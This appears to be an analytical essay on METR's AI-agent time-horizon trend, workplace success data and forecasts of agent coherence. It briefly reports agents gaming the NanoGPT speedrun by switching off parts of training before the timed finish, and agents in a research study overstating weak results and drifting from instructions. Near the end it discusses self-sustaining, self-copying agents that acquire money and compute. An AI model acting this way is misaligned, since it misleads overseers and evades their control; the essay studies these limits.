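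METR partly tested whether memorized solutions inflate time horizons by removing the publicly available tasks. Most models' horizons barely changed, though Claude Opus 4.6's fell sharply. Some of the remaining private tasks may still have solutions available elsewhere, such as puzzles from old hacking competitions. The issues from METR's own code are better evidence because no model could have memorized them, and agents did about as well on them as the horizon curves predicted. However, there were only five issues, and the models tested were from 2024.

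Witkin considers the human times the most serious problem. METR recruited 140 people, mainly through its employees' professional network, and got about three successful attempts per task. He calls generalizing from so few people, all from one network, "unscientific in the extreme". He is right that the sample is too small and unusual to show how long an average programmer would take, but the times are not close to meaningless, because they predict how agents perform. Across METR's original suite, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates, though some of that is because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. A bias shared by all tasks would also leave the doubling time unchanged. In a January note, METR estimated that different reasonable conventions for timing people could change horizons by more than 1.25 times, which is far smaller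 than the growth on the chart.

Finally, Witkin objects that METR paid people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. He also describes bonuses that work against this. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average number of hours people took, and the fastest person received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Suppose the rate is $100 and the average time is two hours. The fastest person, finishing in an hour and a half, earns $150 in wages and $300 in bonuses. Someone who takes three hours earns $300 in wages and a $100 bonus, which is $50 less for twice the time. A person with no hope of finishing first still gains $100 from an extra hour, but could often expect to earn more by moving on to another task. Kwa and colleagues also recorded people's screens and reviewed the recordings.

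Witkin's points about the tasks are therefore stronger than his points about the people. His points about the tasks limit what we can conclude about jobs from the chart more than they undermine the growth it shows on tasks with clear goals.

### Coherence, context or taste?

An agent may fail at messy work because it lacks context, because nobody has told it what counts as success, or because it lacks the taste to tell good work from work that merely functions. It may also start with everything it needs and lose track of it along the way, and only this last failure is part of the coherence gap.

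Researchers could separate these causes by varying what the agent is told and how long the task is. If the agent succeeds once given the missing fact or the standard, it lacked context or a clear goal. If it fails even a short version with the standard stated, it lacks taste or skill. If it meets the standard on short versions but not on long ones, it has lost coherence. METR's studies did not make these comparisons, but their details suggest what caused most of the failures.

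The maintainers' reviews are the weakest evidence about coherence. The original human solutions in that study changed about 17 lines of code on average, so the agents had little to keep track of, yet maintainers rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Poor taste and unfamiliarity with the project's conventions are much more likely causes of those rejections than incoherence.

The 18 open-source issues are harder to classify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote too few tests in 14 of the 15 solutions that METR reviewed. An agent that lost track at random would leave out different things in different runs, so this pattern suggests that the model did not treat thorough tests as part of the job. METR notes that a simple reminder might fix any one of the problems, but it also found that the agent couldn't satisfy all the goals in a single run. Handling several requirements at once is part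 of coherence.

Scoring a philosophical argument requires reading and weighing one text, so a model that does it badly lacks judgement rather than persistence. Designing an evaluation takes longer and could go wrong in more ways, but if the staff found no design worth using, the ideas themselves were probably weak.

The messiness scores combine all of these causes. Irreversible mistakes, changing environments and simultaneous processes test whether an agent can keep track of its work. Unstated scoring rules test whether it can infer a goal, and novel situations test its skill. Kwa and colleagues add the 16 properties together, so we can't tell from their 8.1% penalty how much each one contributes.

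Tasks that give the agent no way to check its answer before finishing deserve separate study. Agents on METR's tasks often recovered from mistakes only after an error message, so tasks without such checks would show whether agents can notice their own errors. If agents improved on these tasks as quickly as on others, that would be better evidence of growing coherence than a longer horizon on tasks where error messages reveal mistakes.

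## Do agents show the same growth in real workplaces?

Companies can avoid part of the benchmarks' bias toward tidy work by recording how agents do on the jobs employees give them. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures of this kind, for its research staff. They show agents improving quickly on tasks of several hours but remaining far below METR's horizons.

### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI first described its method in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These probably include much of the messiest work, because a task without an agreed standard seldom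 has a clear outcome. The figures may therefore somewhat overstate how often agents succeed.

In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. They may have supplied a missing fact or redirected an agent that had lost track of its goal, but the figure doesn't show which.

A second report in November, again titled *Research acceleration* (2026), counts only the tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

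Success varied even more between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

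| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Monitoring a training run can take a whole day, but each check depends little on the one before. Code for running models has to fit into a large existing system. The table's order is therefore roughly what a coherence gap would produce, but agents may also lack the skills or context for the work near the bottom. The rates are not adjusted for task length, so we can't tell from them whether a coherence gap explains the order.

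The rise since March is also harder to interpret because success rates differ between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. Suppose, for example, that researchers delegate only monitoring, at 79% success, and code for running models, at 25%. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, average success rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of work.

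The September report gives some reason to suspect such a shift. Between January and August, researchers' use of agents grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. But they also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would have pulled the average down. Without success rates for each kind of work in each month, we can't tell which effect was larger.

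### Naam's case against the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside AI companies contradict METR's chart. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam compares these figures with estimated 80% horizons for newer models, which are longer than Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of about four hours. The estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. Extending this pattern to newer models gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's workplace figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80%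 horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's main findings are success rates for bands of task length, from which we can estimate an 80% horizon. In the calculation below, we place each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter tasks and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer ones) and find the logistic horizon curve that passes through both rates.

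| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours (reported) | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours (reported) | 13% | 35% |
| Implied steepness b | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

Naam's estimate of 16 minutes is reasonable, since it matches the October figure. The match is partly a coincidence, though, because he had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for tool errors and for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Agents' actual success on short tasks is therefore probably lower than the curve predicts. Impossible tasks have a large effect at high success rates. If one delegated task in ten is impossible, an agent needs 89% success on the others to reach 80% overall.

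The table also supports the best reply to Naam. Over the same seven months, success doubled on the shorter tasks and rose by a factor of 2.7 on the longer ones. The implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest tasks, but still rapid exponential growth. The implied 80% horizon hardly moved, because the curve relating success to task length flattened. Naam and his critics can therefore both be right about the same data if they use different success rates.

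The 80% trend is the less reliable of the two because it comes from extending a curve to task lengths well below those in the data. If October's rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only eight minutes. OpenAI's data on shorter tasks would give a better estimate, but changes in what people delegate would affect that data too. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show how fast horizons there are growing.

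Part of the gap in level may come from whose time is counted, since METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same code. OpenAI describes its estimate as the time a human would take, and that person may or may not already know the company's systems. If they do, 16 minutes of a researcher's time would be between 80 minutes and nearly five hours on METR's scale, a range that includes Claude Mythos Preview's four hours. Naam accepts that this difference could be as much as tenfold but replies that the gap he found is larger. However, his 33-fold figure uses a horizon of nearly nine hours that METR never measured, and the gap is 15-fold if Mythos Preview's four hours are used instead. The true gap is probably between 15-fold and 33-fold, since OpenAI's researchers had stronger models than Mythos Preview by October.

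Naam himself points out that exponential growth closes even large gaps quickly, since a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at four months each. His case therefore depends less on how long workplace horizons are now than on how fast they are growing, and the data on growth are the weakest.

The flatter curve is also consistent with agents staying more coherent over long tasks. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours. But the same pattern could have appeared if researchers changed which tasks they delegated, for example because they learned which long tasks agents could handle.

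### What people still supply

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with agents failing about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks, because the intern works under human direction, and a person who corrects the agent along the way also keeps it coherent.

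People also still mostly choose what to work on. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said that his main idea began to work only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers also complained of "AI slop" that needed close review. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

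By October, OpenAI's researchers were each running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, eleven times as much as in May. Over two thirds of them ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak. Use can grow this way without agents becoming more coherent, because a researcher can divide a project among several agents and keep track of the overall plan. Faster progress at a company, such as the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated for Anthropic, also doesn't show that any single agent can manage a long project.

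### Small improvements to a fast program

Long projects with a clear goal allow a more direct comparison between agents and people. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring agents by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent on the same problem. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

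METR first estimated how much progress costs when people do the work. Two prolific contributors estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labor, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An AI model's estimates from recent contributions were similar. METR then started agents from a record set in March 2026, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let each agent spend more than $10,000. It estimated the agents' expenditure horizons at between zero and about $3,000.

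The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise in the timing. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and the larger one saves a little over a second. METR estimates that people spending $10,000 would have gained about 4%, but this comparison is uncertain because it rests on the contributors' memories of their own effort. METR's setup probably also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of most runs' cost, although METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have improved the best result much.

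Agents typically do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. This could be because agents lose track of what they have tried, but METR explains it differently. It compares optimization to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches soon runs out of apples, however much more it spends. Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice would not double the gain, because the second run would find the same apples.

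The two explanations predict different results when a fresh copy of the agent starts from the improved program. If the first agent stalled because it lost track of its work, the copy should make further progress at the original rate. If the first agent ran out of ideas within its reach, the copy should stall too. METR expects lower returns from any starting point that other agents have already improved, which fits the second explanation. However, it presents the apple-picking model only as a useful picture.

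The speedrun requires little coherence from an agent in any case, because the agent can time each change to see whether it helped, and the work consists of small improvements that people have contributed one at a time. The rules and the timing test kept the project on course, though agents still needed watching because some tried to cheat by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. METR's runs also didn't include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, which might find more improvements.

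### Rewriting Bun

Agents can take on far larger jobs when someone divides the work. One engineer ported Bun, a large program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust using about 50 agent workflows, each a prepared sequence of steps for agents to carry out. Rewriting Bun by hand would take a person a very long time.

A port is unusually easy to divide. The old program already defines what the new one must do, so an agent translating one part needs no overall plan and little knowledge of why the original programmers made their choices. Tests that check Bun's behavior from the outside can run on both versions and expose a bad translation. If the whole port would take a person a year, splitting it evenly among 50 workflows would give each about a week of human work, and the pieces would be smaller if the workflows divided their shares further.

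The success of such a project shows that agents can do a great deal of skilled work under a good plan. It is little evidence that one agent could have kept a year's work consistent, because the consistency came mostly from the engineer, the original program and the tests. This may not matter to a company that wants its software rewritten, but it does matter for work that nobody knows how to divide in advance, such as research.

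### Six days on an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work of that kind. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full internet access to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result.

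The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions similar to the authors' own. But both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.

Kirgis and colleagues traced the failure to five recurring problems, and these differ in what they imply about coherence. Poor judgment of what merits publication and a lack of creativity in fixing a weak design are mostly failures of research skill. The other problems look more like a coherence gap:

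- The agents drifted from explicit instructions on how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Obeying a page limit takes no research talent, yet both papers broke the conference's technical requirements.
- They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.
- They used less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours left, although they could see their spending and had instructions encouraging them to use the rest.

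Feedback did not fix these problems. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched ones the human authors later made. The agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. An agent can often resolve an error message with a single repair, but addressing these reviews would have required abandoning days of work.

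Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether their setup had caused the problems, and saw nearly all of them again. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after these tests, so newer agents may do better.

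In this study, nobody divided the question into pieces or corrected the agents along the way. The agents succeeded at the engineering, where tests and error messages could keep them on course. They failed at the research, where they had to keep the plan coherent on their own, on projects much longer than any benchmark task they had passed. Researchers could test how much of that failure came from lost coherence by giving an agent the original authors' plan and seeing whether it still drifted.

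## How does each side read the trend?

Most people who argue about METR's chart accept that horizons on its tasks have grown fast, but they disagree about what will follow. Some forecasters expect the growth to continue until agents can complete projects of any length, which would close the coherence gap. METR's researchers defend the growth rate but warn against many of the conclusions people draw from it. Critics such as Gary Marcus think the chart shows little about open-ended work, where agents most need to stay coherent on their own.

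### Forecasts of ever longer projects

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used the trend to predict that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At the earlier pace of slightly under two doublings a year, it would have reached a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she predicted more because growth might have sped up.

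A month later, Cotra wrote in her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the forecast already felt much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a horizon of about 12 hours. She didn't take such an uncertain estimate literally, so she looked at the tasks themselves. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

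GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week is at the top of Cotra's January range but well short of the 100 hours in her revised forecast. The revised forecast may still turn out to be only slightly too high. If the horizon was 40 hours in September and doubles every 3.6 months, a model released at the end of December would reach about 85 hours.

Cotra also suspects that horizons lose their meaning at several weeks of work (close to 100 hours). She suggests that many long software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. People can't split up a one-hour job such as debugging a failing test, because the right next action depends on everything before it. The parts of an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, also keep affecting one another. But teams routinely split a month-long project using a design document and a list of tickets, and they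 nearly always break projects of several years into smaller milestones.

If so, agents need to stay coherent only up to a certain length. Agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with manager agents dividing the work, other agents doing it and written records keeping track of the plan. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. By adding people, a team can complete a much larger project in only slightly more time. So if team time is the better measure of difficulty for agents, horizons measured in one person's time should start to grow faster than exponentially.

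Cotra thinks the division of labor probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from seeing the bigger picture, which tickets don't convey, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to see it might take two months. The Bun port supports her argument up to a point, since agents finished a job much longer than any one agent's horizon, but an engineer organized the work. In the six-day study of open research questions, nobody divided the work for the agents, and they stuck with plans that weren't working.

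### The argument from an unlimited horizon

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses a model in which horizons can grow faster than exponentially. The main argument for this is that an artificial general intelligence could do any intellectual work that people can do, however long it takes them, so its horizon would have no limit. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if such an agent ever arrives, horizons must outgrow the exponential before then.

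Kwa calls this a good argument, but it includes no date. It also doesn't fit METR's measure well, because the people METR timed had general intelligence but succeeded on only about half of the 90-minute tasks. An unlimited horizon describes a competent professional who works on a project until it is finished.

An infinite horizon is also a much stronger claim about coherence than a long one. An agent's chance of finishing a task is e^(−C), where C is the hazard added up over the whole task. To succeed at least half the time at every length, the agent must keep C below ln 2, or about 0.69, however long the task gets. Any constant hazard eventually pushes C past that limit. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of failing in each working week has less than a 50% chance of success after 69 weeks. Even the falling hazards that Hamilton estimated add up without limit. The agent would have to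 repair nearly every mistake it makes, and its hazard would have to fall almost to zero as the work went on. Zhao found no model whose hazard clearly falls within a task.

### Why the forecasts moved in November

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts depend mainly on how fast AI is speeding up research, and much less on horizons. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher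 before 2029.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's November report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had given this less than a 4% chance by November. When they keep only the model's runs that match the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

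The forecast implies that the coherence gap will mostly close within about a year, because no company would replace all its researchers with agents that lose track of a project after a week. But the evidence behind the forecast has little to do with coherence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. Research can speed up this way even if people still keep track of the plan.

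Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important parts of the report, saying they could help competitors. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also called for far more and better concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi says the update is in the right direction and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. thezvi adds that one could argue from public models alone that the pace has not changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

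The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The same essay notes that in the original *AI 2027* scenario, agents would by now be completing tasks that take people months. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a week, even at 50% success.

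The optimistic reading would be hard to defend if task horizons passed 100 hours and agents still abandoned their aims on open research questions. It would be much better supported if agents finished open research projects without a human plan as reliably as they finish software tasks of the same length.

### A real trend with a limited meaning

Kwa's January note most fully states the view that many people at METR seem to hold. He stands by the core results but believes readers overstate their precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Errors tend to affect all models in the same direction, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable. He still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

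Two of the limits Kwa lists affect forecasts based on the chart. To convert a horizon into a research speed-up, METR would need to know how much time people working with an agent spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. METR also fits only two numbers per model, so a model that improves on its hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

He does defend the long-run slope. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error in any one model's horizon hardly changes the slope. It would be much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

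An independent check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports him. It reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. AI wrote nearly all the code for this check, so the check also needs review.

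Kwa's main objection to the AI Futures Project's model is that there is very little data on how much faster than exponentially task horizons will grow. The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how hard each doubling is compared with the last. Changing it can move the forecast for the first "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's coding, from 2028 to 2050.

A simplified calculation shows why past data can't settle the question. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before. If g is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − g) months, so the horizon becomes unlimited by the end of that period.

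| Each doubling takes | Time for the next five doublings | Time until the horizon is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last (g = 1) | 20 months | Never |
| 1% less time (g = 0.99) | 19.6 months | 33 years |
| 5% less time (g = 0.95) | 18.1 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 10% less time (g = 0.9) | 16.4 months | 3 years 4 months |

After five doublings, the fastest and slowest cases in the table differ by less than four months. A factor-of-two error in one model's horizon, which is normal for METR, shifts the curve by as much. Data collected until 2028 might therefore not show whether the horizon will become unlimited in 2030 or never will.

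Kwa's caution about what horizons mean has held up better than his forecast of how fast they would grow. In January he still endorsed the paper's straight-line extrapolation, which reaches a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already a working week, so a month is only about two doublings away. Those would take about seven months at the newly reported pace and 14 months at the original one, so the month-long horizon would arrive in 2027 either way.

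METR's November update supports both parts of this position. Kinniment and colleagues' title describes capabilities as rapidly improving and increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America reports that the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. The weakness of this reading is that it predicts little. It would lose its point if a simple conversion turned horizons into success rates on messy work, because the limits of the measure could then be corrected for. Confidence in the trend would be undermined by a flaw that distorted the slope, such as the untested bias in who attempted which tasks.

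### The wrong kind of work

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, some people on social media panicked. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded with several objections in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argued that the chart covers only software, so it doesn't show that the model can do most things people can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing the key plot points sensibly. He also considered a 50% success rate a low bar because reliability has been generative AI's main problem, and said nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He added that tasks of a day or two leave out much of a software engineer's job, which may involve overseeing projects for months or years.

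The objection about reliability was stronger in 2025, when 80% horizons grew much more slowly than 50% horizons. Marcus suspects that much of the recent advance came from adding tools such as code interpreters, automatic verification and better scaffolds, and less from larger models. If he is right, some of the agents' coherence comes from the software around the model and may not carry over to work that the software can't check. METR's basic scaffold limits how much of the early growth these tools could explain, but even that scaffold runs the agent's code and returns the errors.

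A new benchmark, ShellBench, gives both points some support. Its tasks are multi-step personal errands amid emails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT-6 Astra scored highest but completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs. Agents overlooked picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases and recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in one scaffold and 38.1% in another, though the choice of model generally had a larger effect than the scaffold.

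These errands are much shorter than a working week, so GPT-6 Astra's software horizon is a poor predictor of how well it handles them. An agent that misses the school run may have lost track of a constraint it once knew, which is incoherence, or it may never have recognized that the calendar entry mattered. ShellBench doesn't vary the length of its tasks, so we can't use its results to distinguish between these two failures.

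The critics agree that the chart's tasks are much tidier than most real work, but they draw different conclusions. Witkin concludes that the chart has almost no bearing on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Naam argues that horizons for workplace tasks are far shorter and grow more slowly, and Scholl argues that time may not measure difficulty at all. METR also agrees that the tasks are tidier, so the dispute is over how much of the growth would also appear on other work.

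Faster progress outside the benchmarks counts against this reading. OpenAI's workplace figures already count against it somewhat, because they show agents' unassisted success rising quickly during 2026. If success on projects that nobody can score automatically rose at that rate for another year or two, critics would have to give up most of their case.

### One missing skill or several

The readings lead to different expectations about an agent that could sustain itself without people. Such an agent would have to obtain money and computing power, keep its own software running and deal with unexpected trouble for months. People who think few skills are missing can treat coherence as one more ability that larger models and longer training will supply. METR came close to this view when it announced the measure in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues wrote that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing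 together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. If that was right, the growth in task horizons since then may reflect agents gaining that ability.

People who think agents lack many skills can treat "coherence" as a name for several problems. An agent must remember constraints, notice errors that produce no error message, choose what to record and drop a plan that has failed. Getting better at one of these need not make it better at the others. Models that reason before answering stopped copying their earlier mistakes in the adding-up test, but o4-mini, which also reasons, got stuck in loops on web tasks as often as GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.8 kept six days of engineering in order but dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours. These results favor this view, although they come from different models and tests.

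The distinction greatly affects how long an agent could last. Suppose five independent problems can each end a run. One has a 10% chance of doing so in any week, and the other four have a 1% chance each.

| Improvement | Time until half of runs have failed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 weeks |
| Hazard from all five problems halves | 9.5 weeks |
| The four small problems disappear | 6.6 weeks |
| The large problem disappears | 17 weeks |

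If coherence is one ability, scale should have the effect shown in the second row, where each halving of the hazard doubles the survival time. If the problems are separate, developers could fix four of the five and barely extend an agent's run.

An agent that can copy itself might not need to be so reliable, because the population would survive as long as new copies appeared faster than old ones failed. But copies of one model share its weaknesses. METR found that GPT-5 failed some tasks on every run, so a whole population of copies could fail on the same problem.

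### What each reading predicts

The two sides have seldom stated their predictions side by side, so the entries below are inferred from their arguments. The first date range assumes that the 80% horizon reaches a working week two to 3.3 doublings after GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon did, with each doubling taking 3.6 months.

| | Evidence by November 2026 | The gap closes with scale | The trend is real but limited | The trend says little about open-ended work |
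|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | About 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks | Reaches a working week between about April and September 2027, then grows faster | Keeps pace with the 50% horizon on software; levels elsewhere differ widely | Grows on benchmarks but stays far shorter at work, with reliability of 95% or more further behind |
| Messy tasks | 35% unassisted success on tasks of 4–8 hours at OpenAI, and 25% on code for running finished models | Success rises about as fast as on tidy tasks, from a lower start | Success rises, at a rate the chart can't predict | Success rises slowly wherever nobody can check the answer automatically |
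| Runs lasting weeks | Reviewers rejected both papers from agents given six days | Agents, alone or in teams with good records, finish open-ended projects unaided, possibly in 2027 | Agents finish self-contained projects of that length; collaborative ones remain an open question | Agents still drift or need people to correct them, even with horizons above a month |
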